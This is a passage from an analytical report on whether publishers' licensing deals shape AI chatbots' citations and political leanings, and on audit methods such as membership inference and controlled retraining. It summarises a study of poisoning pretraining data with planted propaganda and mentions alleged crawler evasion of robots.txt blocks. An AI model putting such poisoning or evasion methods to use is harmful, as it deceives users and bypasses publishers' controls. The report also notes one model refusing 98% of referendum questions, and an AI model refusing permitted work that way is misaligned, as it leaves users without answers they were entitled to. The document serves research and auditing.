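IPPR names licensing as one reason for the uneven sourcing, since *The Guardian* has an agreement with OpenAI, and warns that smaller and local publishers could lose out if licensed ones appear more prominently. But its figures are weak evidence that licensing made the difference. Gemini used *The Guardian* in 53% of answers, almost as often as ChatGPT did, and IPPR ran the test before Google announced its agreements with publishers in December 2025. ChatGPT hardly cited *The Sun*, although OpenAI listed it among the News Corp titles when it signed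 with the company. *The Guardian*'s website is also free to read, so its articles are easy to retrieve with or without a contract.

### Whether licensed publishers get more citations

Larger counts do show that licensed publishers get more citations. The *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026), from OtterlyAI and PressRanger, matched 129.3 million citations on seven AI search platforms with 91 licensing deals. Both companies serve publishers and public-relations teams. Pages from publishers with an OpenAI deal got 48% more citations on ChatGPT than pages from publishers without one, and 46% more across all seven platforms.

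The second figure undermines the obvious reading of the first. If OpenAI's partners do almost as well on platforms that belong to other companies, most of their advantage must come from something other than OpenAI's licence, such as their size, their reputation or how easily search engines find them. Dividing 1.48 by 1.46 leaves an extra advantage on ChatGPT of a little over 1%. (The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the total for all platforms includes ChatGPT.)

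*Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?*, a study by the marketing software company BuzzStream, found that OpenAI's partners supplied 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations, a larger share than on other platforms. BuzzStream warns against treating this as cause and effect. Across all the AI tools in the study, seven of the ten most-cited news sites were OpenAI partners, and OpenAI had 17 partnerships while Google had one.

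Readers also follow links to licensed publishers more often. Buttle (2025), in *Publishers with AI licensing deals have seven times the clickthrough rate*, reports figures from Tollbit, which monitors AI bots for publishers. The agreements may cause this difference if they affect how ChatGPT displays links, but the figures measure traffic, not politics.

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* scored the political leanings of the cited outlets on a left-to-right scale and counted those in the middle third as centre.

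| Search models from | Left-leaning sources | Right-leaning sources |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% |

Right-leaning outlets were nearly absent from every assistant's citations. OpenAI, which had the most news agreements, had the smallest share of left-leaning sources because it cited centrist ones so heavily. If its agreements influenced these citations at all, they may have made them more centrist.

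The choice of questions also affects the measured lean. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that GPT models with web search tended to cite left-leaning sources with high reliability ratings. But it tested them on claims that PolitiFact had already checked, and between 44% and 59% of responses linked to PolitiFact's own article. The distribution of leaning scores peaked at −0.3, which is PolitiFact's score. Much of the measured lean therefore came from repeated citations of one website.

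### Citations follow access

Google's products provide the best evidence that citations depend on access. In IPPR's test, AI Overviews cited the BBC in 52.5% of answers and Gemini never did, although both use Gemini models. Publishers could opt out of Gemini without affecting their place in Google Search, but they could not do the same with AI Overviews. That difference is enough to explain the gap, without any theory about what Gemini learned from the BBC in training.

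Perplexity cited the BBC in 36% of answers, although the BBC also blocks its crawlers. Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around such blocks. Perplexity says it respects robots.txt and has updated its agreements with the outside crawlers it uses.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, studied the search systems more directly. Over 14 days in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports in six languages. Although the chatbots searched the same web for the same events, each drew on a noticeably different pool of sources. For questions in Hindi, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

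Without web search, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Retrieval failures caused more than 70% of the errors. Suzgun and colleagues caution that a company with more permissive access to the BBC had a built-in advantage, which may partly explain why GPT-5 scored 85.0% while the leading models from Google, xAI and Anthropic all passed 90%.

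These citation patterns would look the same whatever the models' politics were, so they are not evidence that a model's disposition has changed. Citations do affect what users read, and an assistant that relies on one newspaper may well give a one-sided account of the news, but that is an effect of display rights.

### Where models stand without sources

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), the broadest recent measurement, gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates. The questionnaire has 75 questions, such as whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler tested the models between January 2025 and March 2026 and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament.

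All 66 models fell in a narrow region left of the Swiss parliament's centre. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. The leading models from different families gave answers that were 92.3% alike on average, compared with 88.6% for politicians from the same party.

Questions from other countries produce similar results. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asked models about motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments and found centre-left, progressive tendencies throughout, and a bias against right-wing conservative parties.

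Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, used the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice tool, on open models including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek. From each model's agreement with the five parties in their analysis, they worked out how many seats each party would win in an imaginary parliament. The model's position is the average over those seats,

$$\theta=\frac{\sum_i p_i n_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

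where *n<sub>i</sub>* is a party's number of seats and *p<sub>i</sub>* its place on a scale from −1 (Die Linke, the furthest left) to 1 (the AfD, the furthest right). Every model came out left of zero. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were 0.09 to the left on average, those with 32 billion 0.14, and larger ones 0.22. Size made far more difference than nationality: a Chinese model and an American one of similar size and age differed by 0.018. Anyone who compares a licensed company's large model with an unlicensed company's small one could easily mistake this effect for the licence's.

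### The spinning arrow

In "Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?" (2024), Röttger and colleagues objected to such tests because, as Barmettler recounts, a model's results on the Political Compass change when the prompt does. Users seldom ask an assistant to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". When a model is forced to choose, its answer may depend on the order of the options or one word in the instructions, in which case the score reflects the test as much as the model.

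In the German study, one model answered "neutral" to 21 of the 38 statements in German and to none in English. Translation changed a model's position by 0.035 on average, about a quarter of the average lean.

But instability affects comparisons between models less than it affects single scores. Barmettler cites a 2026 study in which the choice of model accounted for over 90% of the variation in results and phrasing for under 2%. If every model is given the same test in the same wording, a difference between two models can be informative even when nobody knows where the true centre is. The study of parliamentary motions also repeated its questions in different words, and the pattern held.

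A more thorough approach replaces the questionnaire with realistic writing requests. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) filled 100 templates modelled on real requests, such as one asking for a letter to the user's boss about a given subject, with 60 issues from American and Chinese news. Three framings and two languages brought the total to 36,000 prompts for each of four models. They checked another model against 500 labels agreed by human annotators, then used it to label each response on a scale from "only pro" to "only con".

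On issues concerning the United States, between 61% and 67% of the English texts were neutral. GPT-4o mini wrote favourably about twice as often as critically (22.1% against 10.5%), while the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was critical more often than favourable (19.2% against 13.7%). Switching the prompt from English to Chinese changed the stances slightly more, on average, than switching between American and Chinese models. These issues, which include the plan to annex Greenland, mostly test attitudes to countries rather than left-right positions, but the same templates would also work for a left-right issue such as rent control.

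As an alternative to the questionnaire, Barmettler gave nine models the government's official summaries of 48 national referenda held since 2021 and asked them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the main set of questions, so the results cover the other eight models. The correlation between how far right a party stood and how much the models agreed with it averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referenda, where most of the models agreed most with parties in the centre. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which way it voted.

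Grok and Mistral rejected nearly every proposal. Grok cast only 3 yes votes out of 48 and turned down both progressive and conservative proposals, which looks like caution about change rather than a political lean.

The centrist result may partly reflect knowledge of the results that models picked up in training. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 47 of the 48 referenda, many of which took place before developers trained the models. Such knowledge would pull a model towards the parties that usually win. The change from a four-point scale to yes or no also accounts for part of the drop in agreement with the left. Even so, a licensed archive could plausibly change a model's answer to an abstract statement about the minimum wage without changing its vote on an actual proposal.

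*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combines four methods. One compares the models' writing with the language of Republicans and Democrats in Congress. Gentzkow and Shapiro measured newspapers in much the same way, so this method could in principle place a model and a licensed newspaper on the same scale.

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluation*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had users judge the slant of models' answers, and the users mostly perceived a left-leaning slant. These perceptions matter for trust, and they are based on the kind of answers people actually read. They are a less precise measure of a model's disposition because they also depend on the reader's politics, and a reader may object to the tone of an answer that takes no position.

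### What the companies measure

OpenAI and Anthropic both published evaluations in late 2025. They are detailed, but neither was built to show which way a model leans.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, running from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 grades the answers. It takes marks off when a model

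- dismisses the user's view,
- amplifies the user's slant,
- presents political opinions as its own,
- covers only one side, or
- refuses without good reason.

On OpenAI's scale of political bias, which runs from 0 to 1 with lower scores being better, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions made the answers less objective than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real-world responses show any sign of political bias, partly because people rarely ask slanted political questions.

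OpenAI left web search out of the evaluation, so the scores at least reflect the model rather than pages it retrieved. But they don't show the direction of any bias. A model that volunteered conservative opinions would lose as many marks as one that volunteered liberal opinions equally often. If *The Wall Street Journal*'s archive had moved GPT-5 to the right, the score could have risen, fallen or stayed the same, depending on where the model started.

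Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares responses to 1,350 pairs of requests, such as requests for the Democratic and Republican cases on healthcare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model helped equally well with both.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

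Anthropic calls the differences among the top four very small. It ran its own models with their system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it acknowledges that such prompts can affect the result considerably. When GPT-5 graded the same pairs as a check, the two graders agreed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. They differed most over Llama 4, so its low score is the least certain of the six. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes this disagreement partly to GPT-5 sometimes accepting a neutral-sounding answer that had not done what the user asked.

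This measure also doesn't show which side a model favours. Anthropic also trains Claude for what it tests, rewarding answers that nobody could identify as conservative or liberal. A model could learn to do this well and still keep a lean that appears when it is forced to choose, as the Llama model in Tam's experiments seems to have done.

### Companies with and without news licences

Anthropic is the closest thing to a control group for licensing. OpenAI holds training rights from at least two publishers, whereas Anthropic had paid no news publisher before it bought election data in November 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published that September, lists public web pages, public and private datasets and synthetic text as training sources, and states that the company's crawler does not open pages behind a login.

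If licensed archives had a large effect, OpenAI's models should stand apart from Anthropic's, and from Chinese models too. On the Swiss questionnaire they don't. Neither a developer's country nor whether it published its models' weights predicted where a model fell. Along the main left–right dimension, the models' average distance from the parliament's centre was 3.64 times the standard deviation between models. One standard deviation is therefore

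$$\frac{1}{3.64}\approx 27\%$$

of the lean that all the models share. A licence that moved OpenAI's models by more than the whole shared lean would be hard to miss. One that moved them by a quarter of it would leave them well inside the cluster.

The differences are smaller still in news summaries. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) had four models summarise 1,018 centrist reports of political events, then measured how closely each summary resembled left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same event. Gemini's summaries were closer to right-leaning coverage than GPT's were, by 0.005 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. GPT did not differ significantly from the two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen. The test does not measure disposition, because the models were given an article to summarise, but the results don't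 suggest that GPT, whose developer has the most licences, has a distinctive slant.

Grok is the only model that sometimes stands apart from the others. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites one evaluation that found it the only right-leaning model among eight, and others that found it left-leaning like most models. Grok's developer, xAI, is not part of any of the main news agreements, so licensing is an unlikely explanation. A model can evidently differ from the rest on some tests without a licensed news archive.

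These comparisons can't rule out a small effect. Only a few companies make leading models, they differ in many ways besides their licensing contracts, and they post-train their assistants towards similar ideals of neutrality. Their models also train on much of the same web text. The open corpora that Ceron and colleagues measured had almost the same political leanings, and the commercial ones may too.

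A model may have learned from a publisher's reporting even without a licence. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on 2,267 stories from Canadian national outlets. No Canadian news organisation then had a licensing agreement comparable to those in the United States and Britain. With web search off, the models showed at least partial knowledge in 74% of responses about events from before their training data ended. For later events, cheaper models were accurate only 11% of the time and the leading ones 7%, so the earlier knowledge almost certainly came from training.

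Some of it may have come from news agencies, Wikipedia or other accounts of the same events, which Bridgman and Owen could not separate from the newspapers' own articles. Whichever route it took, if Canadian reporting reached these models without a contract, licensing the same articles would have added less than the publishers' prominence suggests. The audit did not test local news, where fewer copies exist and a licence might add more.

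### Measurements over time

Comparing one company's models before and after a licensing agreement would remove many of the differences between companies. Several groups have repeated their tests over time, though for other reasons. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* that companies often update their models without telling users, so a measurement can be out of date within a day unless researchers test a fixed version.

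*Changing Tunes* put 200 questions on 12 political topics to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed broadly neutral but moved slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version. They also became more hedged.

A new version of an assistant brings new training data, new post-training and often a new system prompt, and any of these could cause a shift at its release. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of older and newer models on the Swiss questionnaire and found no consistent direction, with six pairs shifting each way. With so few pairs, at least ten would have had to shift in the same direction for the result to be statistically significant.

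Some series of tests cover the dates of licensing agreements. Barmettler's tests began before *The New York Times* licensed its articles to Amazon for training in May 2025 and ended after it, but his analysis of drift pools all the companies. An earlier Peking University study found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted to the right over time while remaining left-libertarian overall (reported in Euronews, 2025). OpenAI was still updating both models when it signed with the Associated Press in July 2023, so that series may span the agreement, but it could not separate the effect of the agency's archive from the effects of OpenAI's other changes.

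OpenAI's own evaluation of political bias covers GPT-4o, released days before the News Corp agreement was announced in May 2024, and GPT-5, released more than a year after it. GPT-5 had a lower bias score, but the score doesn't show which way the bias leans, OpenAI had been working to reduce it, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the agreement covers training. Anthropic has reported on political bias for each of its models since February 2025. Its series is one of the most regular, but almost all of it predates the company's first payment to a news publisher.

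No published series of audits appears to have asked one company's models the same questions before and after a licensing agreement known to cover training, using a score that distinguishes left from right. An archive can affect only models trained after the developer receives it, so the signing date would be the wrong dividing line, and the companies do not disclose which model was the first trained after that.

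## How an audit could detect one publisher's influence

Only the developer of a commercial model can train it with and without a licensed archive and compare the results. Everyone else has to work from the answers of finished models, which can contain evidence that a model was trained on the archive or that its political dispositions changed after the licence began.

### Testing whether a model has seen the articles

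Researchers call this kind of test membership inference because it checks whether a text is a member of the training set. Three versions need only the model's written answers. The tester can give the model the start of a passage and measure how closely its continuation matches the original, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state slogans. The tester can also ask the model to fill in a blanked-out name, or to pick out the original passage when shown it with three paraphrases.

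*Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) tried all three tests on passages from scientific papers. About 100 came from 2020 papers, which the models had probably trained on, and about 100 came from papers published after the models' training data ended. A good test would flag many of the first group and few of the second.

| Test | Model | Older passages flagged | Newer passages flagged |
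|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the original among paraphrases | GPT-4o | 74.5% | 68.8% |
| Pick the original among paraphrases | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.8% | 82.3% |
| Supply a missing name | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 50.0% |
| Continue the passage | GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |

The usual summary of such results is the AUC, the chance that a text from the training set scores higher than a text from outside it. A coin toss gives 0.5. Across the three tests and all the models, the AUC on these papers ranged from 0.42 to 0.56. Stronger models could often work out which passage was genuine whether or not they had seen it, while the continuation test was so strict that it caught almost nothing. (The older passages may not all have been in the training data, which would make the tests look worse than they are.)

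Pooling many passages from one source seems to work better. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) ran the paraphrase test on OpenAI's models, using paywalled text from technical books published by O'Reilly Media, which had no licensing agreement with OpenAI. They cut the books into passages of about 120 words, showed each passage with its paraphrases in all 24 orders, and averaged the results over each book. GPT-4o recognised books published before its training data ended more often than later ones, with an AUC of 0.82.

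That result comes from 24 books, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored only 0.56. One of the three researchers also works for the publisher. Even if GPT-4o did train on the books, the test cannot show where OpenAI got them, because all of them were also in LibGen, a pirate library. A test of newspaper articles would have the same problem, because a model might recognise them from copies on other websites.

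### Why a collection is easier to detect than an article

The most careful measurement of these error rates is in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026). They repeated the official mid-training of OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters, and added one document chosen at random from each of 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty. They compared the result with the developers' original run, which used the same data in the same order without the added documents.

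At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once. If one candidate document in 500 were in the training data, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms. But 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection as a whole, because the small differences between documents add up.

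Banaei and colleagues needed 87 pairs when they compared their model with its published version from before mid-training. No outsider has such a close comparison model for ChatGPT. Tests with no comparison model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance (0.5). *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used 128 comparison models at a time and still got an AUC below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions.

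Many of these tests also need the probability that the model gives each token, which companies often withhold. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test for whole datasets that doesn't need these probabilities. The tester trains the model further on part of the dataset and checks whether its answers on the rest change more than its answers on other text. An outsider can do this only if the company sells further training of its models.

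The choice of comparison text matters just as much. Most of the text that Banaei and colleagues inserted came from scientific papers, and it made other scientific papers more predictable, including ones the model had never seen. This spillover (0.042 per token on a logarithmic scale) was larger than the extra effect of having seen a particular paper (0.023). When they compared 13 unseen papers with unseen posts from a question-and-answer site, the test falsely indicated in over 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers.

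Training a model on one newspaper probably also makes other newspapers easier for it to predict. An auditor who compared how well a model predicts *The Wall Street Journal* and blog posts could therefore wrongly conclude that the model was trained on the *Journal* when it was trained only on the paper's competitors.

Before handing over its archive, a publisher could pick a few hundred paywalled articles at random and hold them back. These would be similar to the delivered articles in date, subject and house style, so if a model predicted the delivered articles better, it would very likely have trained on them. Holding the articles back would cost the publisher almost nothing, but the test works only if they have not leaked elsewhere.

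### A model can retain an archive without adopting its politics

If such a test succeeds, it shows only that the archive was in the training data, not that it changed the model's answers about taxes.

Two experiments on models of similar size differed in how much of the effect of inserted texts survived post-training. Banaei and colleagues put their model and the comparison model through the full official post-training, and 89% of the average trace of the inserted documents survived. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of an induced preference disappeared. The researchers mixed short texts favouring one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, into the pretraining data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. When these texts made up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured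 company in 71.5% of test items, compared with 52.5% without them. After post-training, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%.

The difference fell from 19 points to under 3. The remaining difference may have been noise, since there were only 20 test questions for each pair of companies. The two experiments used different texts and different post-training, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But the experiments do show that a model can retain a trace of a text after the text has stopped affecting what the model favours.

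Graf and colleagues found that about two thirds of the claims they had planted to change a model's beliefs survived when another model rewrote the text. So if a developer turns licensed articles into questions and answers, the trained model could absorb a newspaper's arguments even though a test for the original sentences finds nothing.

A model's failure to reproduce an archive is also weak evidence that the archive was absent from its training data. In the study by Hayes and colleagues, 713 of the 1,000 texts that scored highest on the membership test had been in the training data. The researchers could not realistically extract any of them, because getting even the easiest one with 90% confidence would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

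### Comparing a company's models before and after a licence

An outsider can measure political change directly by putting the same questions to a company's models from before and after a licence. Other things change between versions, so the auditor needs a rival company without the licence and subtracts the change in its models:

$$D=(L_{\text{after}}-L_{\text{before}})-(R_{\text{after}}-R_{\text{before}})$$

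*L* is the percentage of the licensed company's answers that take the newspaper's side, and *R* is the same percentage for the rival. The questions should cover issues on which the newspaper disagrees with other newspapers. The auditor has to choose these issues by reading the newspapers, before looking at any model's answers. Otherwise the auditor could easily pick the issues on which the model happened to shift.

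An audit could, for example, estimate the effect of News Corp's licensing agreement with OpenAI. News Corp announced the agreement on 22 May 2024, according to Axios' *News Corp. strikes content licensing deal with OpenAI* (2024). The original GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so the audit could compare GPT-4o, from before the licence, with GPT-5, from after it. Anthropic had no news licence in those years, so Claude models of about the same ages could serve as the comparison group. Suppose the share of answers that agreed with the *Wall Street Journal* on certain economic questions rose from 50% to 55% for OpenAI's models and from 50% to 53% for Anthropic's. The estimated effect of the licence would be the difference between the two increases, or 2 percentage points.

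This estimate would be right only if the two companies' models would have changed by the same amount without the licence. That is doubtful, because each company was working on political bias in its own way. Testing several versions of each company's models from before the licence would help show whether they were already diverging, which would make the comparison a poor one.

The rival must also not have trained on the same articles. If Anthropic's crawler had collected free copies of them, both companies' models would have shifted, and *D* would understate the archive's effect. Liu and colleagues found that some publishers stop blocking a company's crawler at about the time they sign with that company. OpenAI might then gain newly crawled pages along with the archive, and *D* would measure the effect of both.

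The most serious problem is that OpenAI may never have trained GPT-5 on the News Corp archive. In that case, finding no political shift would not show whether training on the archive would have caused one. An agreement that is on record as covering training would be a better candidate, if the auditor knew which model was first trained on the archive.

A second set of questions can remove some of these problems. If OpenAI simply moved its models to the right, they should move both on issues where the *Journal* agrees with other newspapers and on issues where it doesn't. An effect of the archive should appear mostly on the issues where the *Journal* disagrees. The auditor can therefore calculate *D* for each group of issues and subtract one from the other.

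Researchers also need to test every model the same way, with web search off. Questionnaire results change with the wording, so every model needs the same mixture of questionnaires and ordinary writing requests. Companies withdraw old models, so researchers who want a "before" measurement need to save those models' answers while the models are still available.

If another model grades the answers, its political lean could affect the scores. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) addresses this by repeating its scoring with models that earlier studies had found to lean in different directions, including Grok, Gemini, Llama 4 and DeepSeek. A constant lean in the grader would largely cancel out of *D*. A grader that scored the more hedged style of newer models more favorably could still distort *D* if one company's style had changed more than the other's.

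### How many answers, and how many agreements

Small effects need a lot of answers. Suppose that an auditor wants to tell a model that takes the newspaper's side 50% of the time from one that does so 52% of the time. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of independent answers needed from each model is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

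With *p<sub>1</sub>* = 0.50 and *p<sub>2</sub>* = 0.52, this gives about 9,800 answers per model. The before-and-after comparison involves four models, each with its own random error, so it needs about 19,600 answers from each, or 78,400 in total. At 500 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost only about $400, not including grading.

The harder word in that calculation is "independent". Ceron and colleagues collected about 516,000 answers per model, but to only 239 statements, and answers to the same statement tend to resemble each other. If *J* statements each get *m* answers with a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth only

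$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Jm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.2, the 516,000 answers would be worth about 1,200. Asking each statement more often would barely help. The auditor would need nearly 2,000 different statements to reach the equivalent of 9,800 answers. (This may be too pessimistic, because putting the same statements to every model cancels out some of the differences between statements.)

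An auditor with a large archive might be able to find 2,000 questions on which one newspaper differs from the others, though it would be difficult. The auditor would have no similar way to overcome the shortage of models and licensing agreements.

Suppose new versions of a model typically shift by 3 percentage points in either direction for reasons unrelated to licensing. The difference between one licensed company and one unlicensed rival would then typically vary by 3√2, or about 4.2 points, no matter how many answers the auditor collected. Detecting a licensing effect of 2 points would therefore take about 36 pairs of licensed and unlicensed companies, but only three news agreements are on record as covering training. With a single pair, the effect would have to be around 12 points to be detected.

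One way to get more out of a single agreement is to use the newspaper's whole pattern of positions. For each issue *k*, let *d<sub>k</sub>* be the newspaper's stance minus the average stance of other newspapers, and let *D<sub>k</sub>* be the before-and-after result for that issue alone. The auditor calculates

$$b=\frac{\sum_k d_k D_k}{\sum_k d_k^2}$$

which is positive if the model moved towards the newspaper on the issues where the newspaper is unusual. The auditor then repeats the calculation for 19 similar newspapers that have no licence. If the licence had no effect and the 20 newspapers were otherwise interchangeable, the licensed one would come out on top only once in 20 times.

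If another pro-market paper has almost the same pattern of views as the *Journal*, a model that moves towards one also moves towards the other. The method could then show that the model had moved towards that kind of newspaper, but not which archive was responsible or whether any archive was. An outlet with an unusual combination of views would be much easier to trace than one with a conventional set.

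### Training with and without the archive

An auditor inside the company can avoid most of this guesswork by adapting Banaei and colleagues' experiment. The auditor starts from the model as it was before mid-training and runs that stage twice, once with the archive and once with other text in its place, keeping everything else the same. Both versions then go through identical post-training and answer the same political questions.

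The text that replaces the publisher's archive affects what the result means. With general web pages, the auditor can measure the effect of including the archive rather than no extra newspaper, while a rival newspaper's archive of the same size shows what is distinctive about this publisher. A full audit would include both comparisons.

Mid-training a small model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens would cost about $19,000. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which comes to about 4.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. An A100, an older Nvidia chip, would need roughly 9,300 hours at 40% of its top speed, priced here at $2 an hour.

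One run of each version isn't enough, because two runs with the same data in a different order will give slightly different answers. If that random variation typically amounts to 1 percentage point, detecting an effect of 2 points would take about six runs of each version. The 12 runs would cost around $220,000, plus post-training, and a third version with a rival newspaper would raise the total by half. The 1-point figure is a guess. Banaei and colleagues found very little variation between runs in how predictable a text was, but they did not ask their models about politics.

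An auditor who tested only a small model could overstate the effect on a larger commercial one. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, the smallest model kept about 40% of the induced preference after post-training, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Testing models of several sizes would show whether the effect shrinks as models grow.

Repeating the experiment at full size would be expensive but feasible. For a hypothetical commercial model that uses 200 billion parameters per token and mid-trains on 1 trillion tokens, one run would cost about $2.5 million on H100 chips at $3 per chip-hour. A developer could run one pair at that size and use smaller models to estimate the random variation. Repeating pretraining as well would cost many times more, so an audit of an archive used in pretraining would probably have to rely on small models.

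The auditor should also copy the developer's learning-rate schedule, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Banaei and colleagues found that documents inserted early in mid-training left a large trace that later training mostly erased, while documents inserted late left a smaller trace that mostly survived. By the end, the two were about equally detectable because the developers had steadily reduced the learning rate. With another schedule, the archive's position in the training data could matter much more.

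### Tracing an answer back to the articles

Data attribution tries to estimate the same effect without retraining. The best-known method uses influence functions, which approximate how a model's answer would change if a training text were removed. For an archive *A* in a training set of *N* texts, the estimate is

$$\Delta f\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z\in A}\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

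Here *f* could be how much more likely the model is to agree than disagree with a rent cap. ∇*f* describes how that preference changes when the weights *θ* change, and ∇*L* describes how the model's loss on article *z* changes with the same weights. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises as the weights move. An article has a large influence if training on it moves the weights in a direction that changes the preference but barely raises the loss on the other data.

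Processing a 1.75-billion-token archive this way would cost a few hundred dollars for the 7-billion-parameter model, not counting the cost of estimating *H*. The method also gives a figure for each article, so the auditor could see whether a shift comes from editorials, news reports or one columnist.

The formula is reliable only for small changes to a model whose training has fully settled. Removing millions of articles is a large change, and developers stop training large models well before they settle. *H* would have 7 billion rows and columns, so the auditor can only approximate it. The basic formula also treats training as a single stage, but post-training may have reversed the archive's effect.

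It is also hard to divide credit among similar articles. Banaei and colleagues cite Grosse and colleagues, who found that related passages, as well as exact copies, raise the probability a model assigns to a text. If ten newspapers print the same warning about rent caps, removing any one of them from the training data will change the model little. That small estimate is correct for a single licence, but adding up all ten would understate the newspapers' combined effect on the model.

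Influence functions are most useful for deciding what to test. An auditor could use them to find the articles and issues with the largest estimated effects, then retrain a small model without those articles. If the model's answers changed as predicted, the estimates for the rest of the archive would be more believable.

### Following the archive through the filters

Some auditors might get access to the training data but no computing power. They could still find out how much of the archive the model received. Graf and colleagues did something similar for propaganda on the open web by estimating what fraction of it survived each stage, from web page to finished corpus, and multiplying the fractions. For a licensed archive of *A* tokens, the equivalent calculation is

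$$w=\frac{k\,A\,s_1s_2s_3}{T}$$

where the three *s* terms are the fractions that survive text extraction, the removal of duplicates and quality filtering. As before, *k* is the number of times the developer shows the text, and *T* is the total number of tokens in the stage. If 95%, 80% and 60% of a 1.75-billion-token archive survive, about 0.8 billion tokens remain. Shown twice in a mid-training stage of 100 billion tokens, they make up 1.6% of it.

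The auditor should measure the archive's slant before and after filtering, since a filter might discard more news briefs than opinion columns. Ceron and colleagues' software for classifying stances would be a reasonable start. On 200 documents from a training corpus, it found 88% of the stances that human annotators had marked, and 77% of the stances it reported were correct. On law and order, only 69% of the stances it reported were correct, so people would have to check a sample of its results.

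Labelling a sample of 10,000 articles would cost little compared with training a model. The result could rule out the archive's influence but could not demonstrate it. There would be little reason to pay for training experiments if the developer never trained on the archive, or if the archive's slant matched that of the surrounding text.

### What the law makes developers disclose

Three sets of rules now require some disclosure about training data or political neutrality. The EU's AI Act has required a public summary of training content for new general-purpose models since August 2025. Models already on the market have until August 2027, and the European Commission could begin enforcing the rule in August 2026 under the Act's timetable. California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. A US presidential order of July 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking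 and ideologically neutral. Guidance issued that December gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

| Rule | What it reveals about licensed text | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU summary template | Whether the developer has commercial licences, and for what types of content | Licensors' names, and the share of each archive |
| California's AB 2013 | Sources or owners of datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed any, in a high-level summary | The share of each dataset, the training stage and the number of repetitions |
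| US federal purchasing rules | Nothing specific; they concern documents such as usage policies, model descriptions and evaluations | The training mixture |

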